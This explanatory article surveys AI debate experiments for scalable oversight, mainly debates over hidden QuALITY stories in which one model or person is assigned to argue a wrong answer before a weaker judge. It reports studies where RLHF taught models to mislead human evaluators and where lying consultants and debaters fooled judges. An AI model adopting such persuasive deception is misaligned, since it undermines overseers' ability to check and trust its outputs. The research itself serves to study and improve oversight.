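# Hidden texts in AI debate experiments: can missing information stand in for missing ability?

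## Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check by themselves. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). From 2023, several research groups tested it by giving the debaters a text and hiding it from the judge. Their results are relevant to superhuman AI only to the extent that a judge who has not read the text resembles one who is less capable than the debaters.

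Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker supervisor can accurately supervise a stronger AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds that the supervision, whether labels, rewards or critiques, has to stay reliable after models reach human level. The problem is still open, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping human feedback meaningful as a major challenge as tasks outgrow what people can evaluate.

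### Where human feedback fails

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

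There is evidence of this from models well short of superhuman. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training raised people's approval of a model's outputs without necessarily making them more correct, and that evaluators accepted wrong outputs substantially more often than before training. On a question-answering task, evaluators also marked more wrong arguments as right with complete confidence. Models optimised for a better reward misled people far less often when the models were wrong, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem.

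Raters can fall short for different reasons. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a trainer would want an expert to read every line of every training example. An expert could do this, but it would be prohibitively expensive. In other cases, the flaw may be too subtle for the rater to see, or the argument may rest on concepts the rater doesn't have, and then more time might not help.

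This doesn't matter much where a program can check the work, as with code that has to pass tests. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that models now rival the best humans in some of these domains but lag behind in work that is harder to verify, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Training for that work still relies on human labels or on ratings from other models.

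Irving and colleagues arranged tasks by what a human can contribute to training. For the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. For harder tasks, the person cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise it, as with a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, and this is enough for RLHF. For still harder tasks, the person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. A second model might point out flaws in an answer, but the person may be unable to judge whether those flaws are real, so someone then has to point out the flaws in the criticism. Debate is the continuation of this process.

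### The debate game

In its simplest form the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning.

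Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that Bali isn't possible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

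The full case for a destination would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the most damaging reply available at every step. Their path is then evidence about the whole tree, roughly as an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and learn which of them is probably better. This works only if debaters stick to their original claims. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob has already found a sufficient answer to her first claim.

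Debate is primarily a training method. The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as when DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its system for Go and chess. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the rest of the debate.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, a debater who lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would then be the game's equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. The debaters also need to be evenly matched, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

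They themselves worried that a judge might hold a false belief that no argument would shift, or might be unable to follow a debate about unfamiliar mathematics. Obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate, also threaten the claim.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning one debater to be honest and the other to lie. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play perfectly would adopt it. Most later experiments also assign the answers.

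### The complexity claim

Irving and colleagues supported their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution *x* and H only has to check it, H can also answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify even when they are hard to find.

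An opponent extends it again. Alice proposes *x*, Bob looks for an objection *y*, and the answer to the question *q* is yes if there is some *x* that survives every *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each additional statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets H decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

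Counting primes shows how debate can work. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are among numbers of up to 100 bits. There are about 10³⁰ such numbers, far too many for the judge to test. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after about 100 rounds they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to check that her counts add up at each step and test that one number. If Alice's original total were correct, Bob would have no way to win.

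The judge in this game has all the facts it needs. It knows what a prime is and sees the entire question, but it lacks the computing power to do the count.

Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, and it rests on strong assumptions about the players. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. An honest Alice has to know the number of primes, and the best known algorithm for finding it takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits. The judge, H, is a fixed algorithm whose verdict defines the right answer, so the theorem doesn't account for a judge who is prejudiced or sometimes inattentive.

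Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that assuming unlimited debaters leaves open whether the dishonest side would gain an advantage when computing power is limited. They designed other versions of the game in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an unlimited opponent, and a human has to answer only a fixed number of questions however long the computation is. These versions work only if the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that a person with enough care and time could check in full. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the guarantees also apply only to debaters whose training has converged. Their own experiments, like many others, prompt existing models to debate without training any.

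### Direct answering and consultancy

The simplest baseline for testing whether debate helps is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question with no help from a stronger model. It measures what the judge already knows or can guess. If judges are no more accurate after a debate than they are by direct answering, the debate hasn't helped them answer.

Michael and colleagues introduced a second baseline, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In consultancy, however, experimenters make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser is often dishonest and the rater cannot tell. It also makes consultancy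 comparable to a debate between two answers, because the judge starts from even odds in both.

Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time may make consultancy too easy to beat, since a real model may well be right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes the baseline weak. Some experimenters therefore use open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues consider this the cleaner comparison, because the judge still hears only one side but the model isn't required to argue for something false.

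### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practise oversight before superhuman systems arrived. Her starting example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user. She suggested picking a task where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. She called this "sandwiching". The non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who mark the result only at the end.

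Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using the answer keys of two existing datasets in place of the experts. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions, many requiring specialised knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five. They could chat freely with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes.

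| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but still much worse than the experts. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group who did better alone than the model did, so the figures for people come from only four participants per task. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system would. They sometimes believed plausible but false claims from the model because they had little means of checking them.

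Participants lacked specialised knowledge on MMLU, whereas on QuALITY they were able to answer but did not have time to read the passage. A commenter on Cotra's post had described this shortcut of taking people who can solve a task and making them unable to, either by giving them too little time or by withholding some relevant facts.

Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching stops being possible once a model is better than every human at the task. She guessed that techniques that had worked across many domains and skill levels would keep working as models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That guess is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for models that far exceed the best humans.

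Testing debate requires a judge who is weaker than the debaters and an answer key to show whether the judge chose correctly. In 2022 and 2023, no AI system broadly exceeded human ability, and questions that only such a system could answer would have had no answer key. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this problem and proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that extra knowledge stands in for greater ability. They tried this themselves on images of handwritten digits. Michael and colleagues applied it to language as a variant of sandwiching, with skilled human debaters standing in for future AI systems. They took questions and answers from the QuALITY dataset and made the judge weaker by letting only the debaters read the story.

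## How a hidden-text debate is run

### Digits and pixels

Irving and colleagues ran their 2018 experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Each debater named a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and could reveal only pixels from the digit's strokes. The judge, a small neural network, picked whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels.

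The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen stroke pixels. They used its accuracy on random pixels as the baseline.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar names a digit first | Honest debater's win rate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to name a digit, it played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the honest debater lost the image if the liar fooled the judge in any of these games. The improvement therefore doesn't come from giving the judge two options instead of ten. Making the liar commit mattered a great deal, because otherwise it could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels came to resemble. A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's moves by playing out thousands of possible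 continuations against the judge.

Most successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rule about stroke pixels kept the honest debater from showing the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

In the digit game, the debaters have information the judge lacks, and giving the judge that information would remove their advantage. An ordinary image classifier that sees every pixel can read the digit without any debate.

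Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could describe the picture freely but reveal only one pixel. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie. They suggested a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page and a budget of one revealed word, much like the later experiments with stories. In all these games, whatever the debaters reveal has to be genuine. Just as two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it, these debates need to give the judge some real evidence.

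### Judges who could skim the story

In the first debates about QuALITY stories, judges could see the full text, but only for 90 seconds. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired experienced writers to read each story and argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, and the writer added one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers. Some saw only the story, some saw the story and the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

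Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments didn't help. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was partly because each writer had argued independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws.

In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% of questions correctly, against 74.8% for judges who saw only the excerpts, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure, the arguments again made no significant difference. Poor writing doesn't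 seem to explain the result, since reviewers rated the arguments' quality above seven out of ten on average.

Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the story completely and found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the three explanations they gave for the different result. In the 2023 debates, the judge decided when to stop, could question the debaters, and could not read any of the story. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

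Later evidence points towards the hidden story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took stories from the same dataset, hid them from the judges, and used language models as debaters. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. Neither long debates nor questioning seems necessary, although Michael and colleagues' debaters were people and might have made better use of both.

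Hiding the story gives debate much more room to help. A judge who has the text and 90 seconds can ignore the arguments and search for the answer, and reading the arguments leaves less time for the story. Debate then has to improve on a judge who can already find many of the answers. Without the story, a judge who answers directly has little to go on besides the wording of the options, and a judge who sees a debate learns about the plot only from debaters who are trying to win.

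### Stories and questions

A hidden-text debate needs questions that are hard to answer without the text but have a clear answer for anyone who has read it. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected multiple-choice questions from people who had read a whole story or article. Other people then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and others with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Only half of the questions were answerable within the 45-second limit, so skimming and keyword searches often fail.

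Khan and colleagues used only the science-fiction stories, which come from the free online library Project Gutenberg. Their median length is about 7,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them, and knowledge of the real world is little help in working out the plot. A question had to meet five conditions:

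- Every careful reader chose the correct answer.
- Fewer than half of the hurried readers did.
- Every careful reader considered the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Careful readers gave it an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the story it required.
- The answer that readers voted for matched the one the question's writer had marked as correct.

QuALITY questions have four answer options, but a debate needs two, so Khan and colleagues paired the correct answer with the best distractor, the wrong option that readers considered most plausible. A judge who guesses will therefore be right half the time. For the human judges, they also checked the questions by hand and removed any that no longer made sense, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

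The filters give the experimenters a dependable answer key. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, corrected or deleted some QuALITY questions because of annotation errors. Requiring careful readers to agree on the answer should remove many of these errors, but it also excludes questions on which careful people disagree, and a human supervisor may need the most help with those.

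*L-Eval* also found that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text. This suits a debate with short speeches, where a debater may win by quoting the right passage. It also means the judge will rarely have to follow a long chain of reasoning.

### One debate from start to finish

In the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, the two debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Each copy received the full story, the question, both answers and an instruction to argue for one of them. Their instructions differed only in the assigned answer, and neither was told which answer was correct. In earlier trials, a model that knew it had the wrong answer often admitted this to the judge.

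A debate lasted three rounds. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's new argument until the next round. Before writing, each debater reasoned in a section that neither its opponent nor the judge could read. In the first round, Khan and colleagues told each debater to consider what the judge needed to know about the story, plan an argument and select quotations. In the second round each debater listed the biggest flaws in its opponent's case, and in the third it prepared replies to the criticisms it had received.

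Each argument could contain at most 150 words, which limited the whole transcript to 900. Khan and colleagues imposed the limit because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo draft sixteen versions of each argument. A second model, which had no access to the story, selected the version most likely to convince a judge. The process did not use the answer key.

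In an invented example, Mara runs a refuelling station in deep space, and the question is why she switches off its beacon. The correct answer is that she wants to keep a passenger liner away from the station's leaking reactor. The wrong answer, that she wants to hide stolen ore from company inspectors, is plausible because she has in fact stolen some.

In the first round, the debater with the correct answer quotes "The liner was six hours out, and the reactor was still leaking," but leaves out the ore. Its opponent quotes Mara's remark "Let the inspectors look for me in the dark" and leaves out the leak. Both quotations are genuine, and the judge can't yet tell which one explains the beacon.

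In the second round, each debater sees the other's opening. The correct debater replies that Mara made her remark a week earlier, and quotes "By Tuesday the inspectors had come and gone." Its opponent objects that nothing so far shows Mara caring about the liner, and quotes "Strangers had never cost her a night's sleep."

In the third round, the correct debater answers this objection by quoting "'Turn back,' she whispered to the dot on the screen. 'Please turn back.'" The opponent argues that the inspectors might return, and quotes Mara saying "They always come back." The judge has now seen six short quotations from a story of several thousand words. It will probably choose correctly, because the whispered plea fits the liner better than it fits the inspectors. But it still can't check when Mara made her remark about the dark, and has to rely on the correct debater's claim.

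Khan and colleagues asked model judges to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each side before choosing an answer. These judges sometimes favoured an answer because of its position, so each one judged every transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Human judges divided their confidence between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, but could not choose 50%. They also had to explain their decision in writing. In an interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds.

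### The quote checker

A judge who can't see the story needs a way to tell real quotations from invented ones, so Khan and colleagues used a program called a quote checker. Debaters put special markers around each quotation. The program ignores punctuation and capitalization and searches the story for exactly the same string of characters. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Judges should also distrust any quotation that lacks the markers.

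Model judges did not use the labels until their instructions stressed them. Khan and colleagues altered some transcripts so that one debater's verified quotations carried the unverified label. With the first set of instructions, this made no difference to the judge's accuracy. After they rewrote the instructions to stress that only verified quotations deserved trust, accuracy was low when the correct debater's quotations were labelled unverified and high when the incorrect debater's were. Human judges seem to have needed less persuasion, as 81% of those who completed a survey reported relying mostly on quotations.

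The checker doesn't test whether a debater has used a quotation fairly. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the question was what a character named Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, two aliens talk about their work there. Paul says he is researching humanoid flesh as a source of protein, and the narrator says that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer attributed the narrator's words to Paul, and the checker verified them because they were genuine. The correct debater protested but kept repeating a single quotation that didn't show who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. It would have helped to settle the matter if the debater had quoted the next line of the story, in which Paul frowns and complains that such tourism could spoil a lot of good meat.

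To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues had debaters use quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Consultancy showed the same pattern. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments, because the two together are more natural for people to read.

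This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, in which excerpts made judges more accurate and arguments did not, although those judges were people who could skim the story and this one was a model with no access to it. In both experiments, much of the benefit came from showing the judge well-chosen excerpts.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the checker, a debater could invent a rival story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell that it was invented. In the example above, Mara's opponent could describe a scene in which she shuts off the beacon as the inspectors' ship approaches. The correct debater could deny that the scene existed, but the judge would then have to choose between two unsupported claims.

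The researchers expect debates on other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data for physics or simulators for mathematics. A debater may also rely on knowledge that a model absorbed in training and can't trace to a particular document, and no tool can easily verify such knowledge.

### Trials without a hidden text

Before settling on hidden stories, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. In the first set of trials, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten existing benchmarks, including MMLU. It was less accurate when judging a debate than when answering alone with the best of several standard prompting methods, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

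Khan and colleagues also tried a capability gap, where the debaters can work out or check things that the judge cannot, even when both see the same material. GPT-4 debated, with Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, as the judge. On MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than when answering directly. The researchers guessed that the judge's reasoning limited the result, since a weak judge may not be able to tell which of two competent arguments is sound.

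Many benchmark questions also proved hard to debate. A model assigned the wrong answer to a mathematics problem has to write a convincing proof of something false. GPT-4 and similar models often conceded or pointed out errors in their own arguments. Khan and colleagues attributed this to RLHF, which rewards honesty to some extent. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. When a debater concedes, the judge looks accurate, but this doesn't show that debate works. Stories were easier to debate because a long narrative usually contains some lines that seem to support the most plausible wrong answer.

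Harder questions might have made the judge need more help. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts, with answers that are difficult to find online. GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% of them correctly. The debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument, so they were little help to the judge. Khan and colleagues describe this finding as anecdotal and give no accuracy figures for it.

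Hiding a story avoided these difficulties. The debaters needed no specialist knowledge because they could find the answer in the story, and the judge had to rely on them because it could not read the story itself. Hiding the story also let Khan and colleagues use GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model available to them, as the judge. Weaker judges gave confusing results and were more easily misled by trivial points.

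Debate had not helped when the judge could see the question in full, which is partly why the researchers moved to a hidden-text task, where it did help. Their earlier trials are weak evidence against debate in general, because the researchers only prompted existing models and did not train any to debate. Khan and colleagues recommended trying weaker judges again once better models arrived, especially on difficult questions like those in GPQA. Kenton and colleagues tested debates of this kind later in 2024.

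## What the judges' scores show

### Human debaters and a lone consultant

Michael and colleagues ran their hidden-text debates with 19 people from New York University, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Each judge began by reading the question and estimating how likely each answer was. In 91% of debates this estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges could infer almost nothing about the answer from the question alone.

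A debater's speech could contain up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation. A consultant had twice that allowance, so that each round gave the judge the same amount of text in both formats. Judges decided when to stop, and they competed for the best average score:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is immediately certain of the correct answer scores 0. One who answers 50–50 without asking for another round scores −1, and one who ends up 95% confident in the wrong answer scores −4.3 or lower.

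People judged every session, but in some sessions GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, and judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to support everything with quotations because the judge has no reason to take their word for it. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

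The statistical evidence for the ten-point difference is not strong. A gap that large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference only just passed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

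The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated passages it had already used, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it worse at responding to its opponent.

GPT-4 was also bad at lying. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues think a badly told lie may give the consultant away, while judges always have some doubt about an honest consultant. Human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40% of the time when defending the wrong answer. The 80% accuracy of GPT-4 consultancy therefore depends on the model's lies being easy to spot, which is a poor basis for supervising more capable models.

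Only the judges of human debates scored better on average than they would have by answering 50–50 at the start, which scores −1. Judges can be right 80% of the time and still score below −1 if they are overconfident. A judge who was 95% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time would average about −0.92, and asking for three extra rounds each time would lower this to −1.07. Judges were overconfident even in human debates, where those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

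### Model debaters that help

Khan and colleagues did find a benefit from debate when the debaters were language models. The figures below come from their main experiments, in which GPT-4-Turbo served as debater, consultant and model judge.

| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
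| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not tested |

The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, without using the answer key. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy whether or not the judge could ask questions, although the evidence was much stronger when the judge could not (p = 0.001) than when the judge could (p = 0.048). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 better after debates than after consultancies.

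Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiment with human debaters, told Quanta Magazine that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results." Other results from Khan and colleagues support this. Human judges were less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo.

Human and model judges differ most in consultancy, where people were right 78% of the time and the model 54%, barely better than guessing. Model judges readily believe even unverified quotations, which may be part of the reason. This leaves them little protection against a lone consultant, whereas in a debate they can't believe one side without disbelieving the other.

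Human judges were somewhat underconfident after debates. If a supervisor had discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts would have remained, and 94% of those would have been correct. In practice, a supervisor could send the uncertain cases for a closer look. The model judge was overconfident after both debates and consultancies.

When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different human judges gave each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the model judge raised accuracy by about four points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes in debate varied from one verdict to the next, so voting could correct them, while its mistakes in consultancy tended to recur.

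### The persuasiveness tournament

When two copies of a model debate, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the copy with the correct answer wins. Making both copies more persuasive could raise or lower this share, depending on which side benefits more. Khan and colleagues studied this in a tournament of 20 debaters.

The researchers built the debaters from four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Some debaters wrote one draft of each argument, and others chose from several. Some revised their draft after another model criticised it. Opponents debated each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither benefited from having the easier side. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

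A full tournament would have needed 190 pairings. The researchers used a Swiss-style tournament instead, as chess organisers often do, in which each player meets a few opponents with similar records. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another:

expected win rate of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two players' ratings. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft to zero. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts had a rating of 141 across the model judges, which corresponds to beating single-draft Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time.

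An Elo rating depends on which debater the judge picks, not on which answer is correct. Developers could therefore measure persuasiveness, and train models to increase it, on questions whose answers nobody knows. That would be dangerous if persuasive models were better at defending wrong answers, so the researchers also rated each debater separately on defending correct answers and on defending wrong ones.

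Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same model debate each other on a different set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and this was also true with GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2.1 as the judge.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As consultants chose from more drafts, those with the wrong answer gained more than those with the correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers think RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones. When half the consultants have the wrong answer, very persuasive ones are also bound to lower the judge's accuracy, because a judge who is always convinced is right half the time. Debate doesn't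 have this limit, because two debaters can't both convince the judge.

Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people. Judges' accuracy was higher with the more skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% versus 78%), but lower with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Khan and colleagues describe the tournament as weak evidence that debates between perfect players would reveal the truth. The most persuasive debater they tested was GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, and choosing from 32 brought no further gain. The trend was also less clear when the model selecting the drafts differed from the judge. Choosing from drafts pushes a model to win much less strongly than training would, and training could lead the model to strategies that never appear among a few drafts.

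Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones, so their judges saw more genuine evidence from the hidden story. That could explain part of the rise in accuracy even if true answers were no easier to argue for than false ones.

Results from human judges partly supported the trend. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. People were less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but their results for the two were very similar despite the 139-point gap. Arguments that persuade a model don't necessarily persuade people to the same extent.

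### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues were surprised that asking questions didn't help human judges in debates, since a judge can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever seems most uncertain. Model judges became less accurate when a model asked the questions.

One possible explanation is that the opposing debater already does much of the probing. Each debater looks for the weakest point in the other's case, and a judge who knows nothing about the story may not find a weaker one. In consultancy only the judge can probe, and there the model judge did improve with more rounds of questions. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant as the questioning went on.

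The result doesn't rule out that judges' questions could be useful in other settings. A judge who lacks only the facts of a short story rarely needs an explanation, but one who has trouble following an argument might benefit greatly from asking for one.

### Where the verdicts went wrong

Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong verdicts by human judges in the final test. Some verdicts had several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

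| Contributing cause | Wrong debate verdicts | Wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Correct debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show by quotation | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer needed large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
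| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |

The most common problem in debates was that the correct debater didn't quote a line in the story that would have settled the question, and often repeated an old quotation instead. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, not the judges, were the main limit on accuracy. Human debaters had a similar weakness. Michael and colleagues found that the correct debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, although there were only about 25 such debates.

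As models improve, debaters on the correct side should choose better quotations, which might raise judges' accuracy, but their opponents could also become better at finding misleading lines. The tournament suggests that the correct side gains more, at least over the range of debaters that Khan and colleagues tried.

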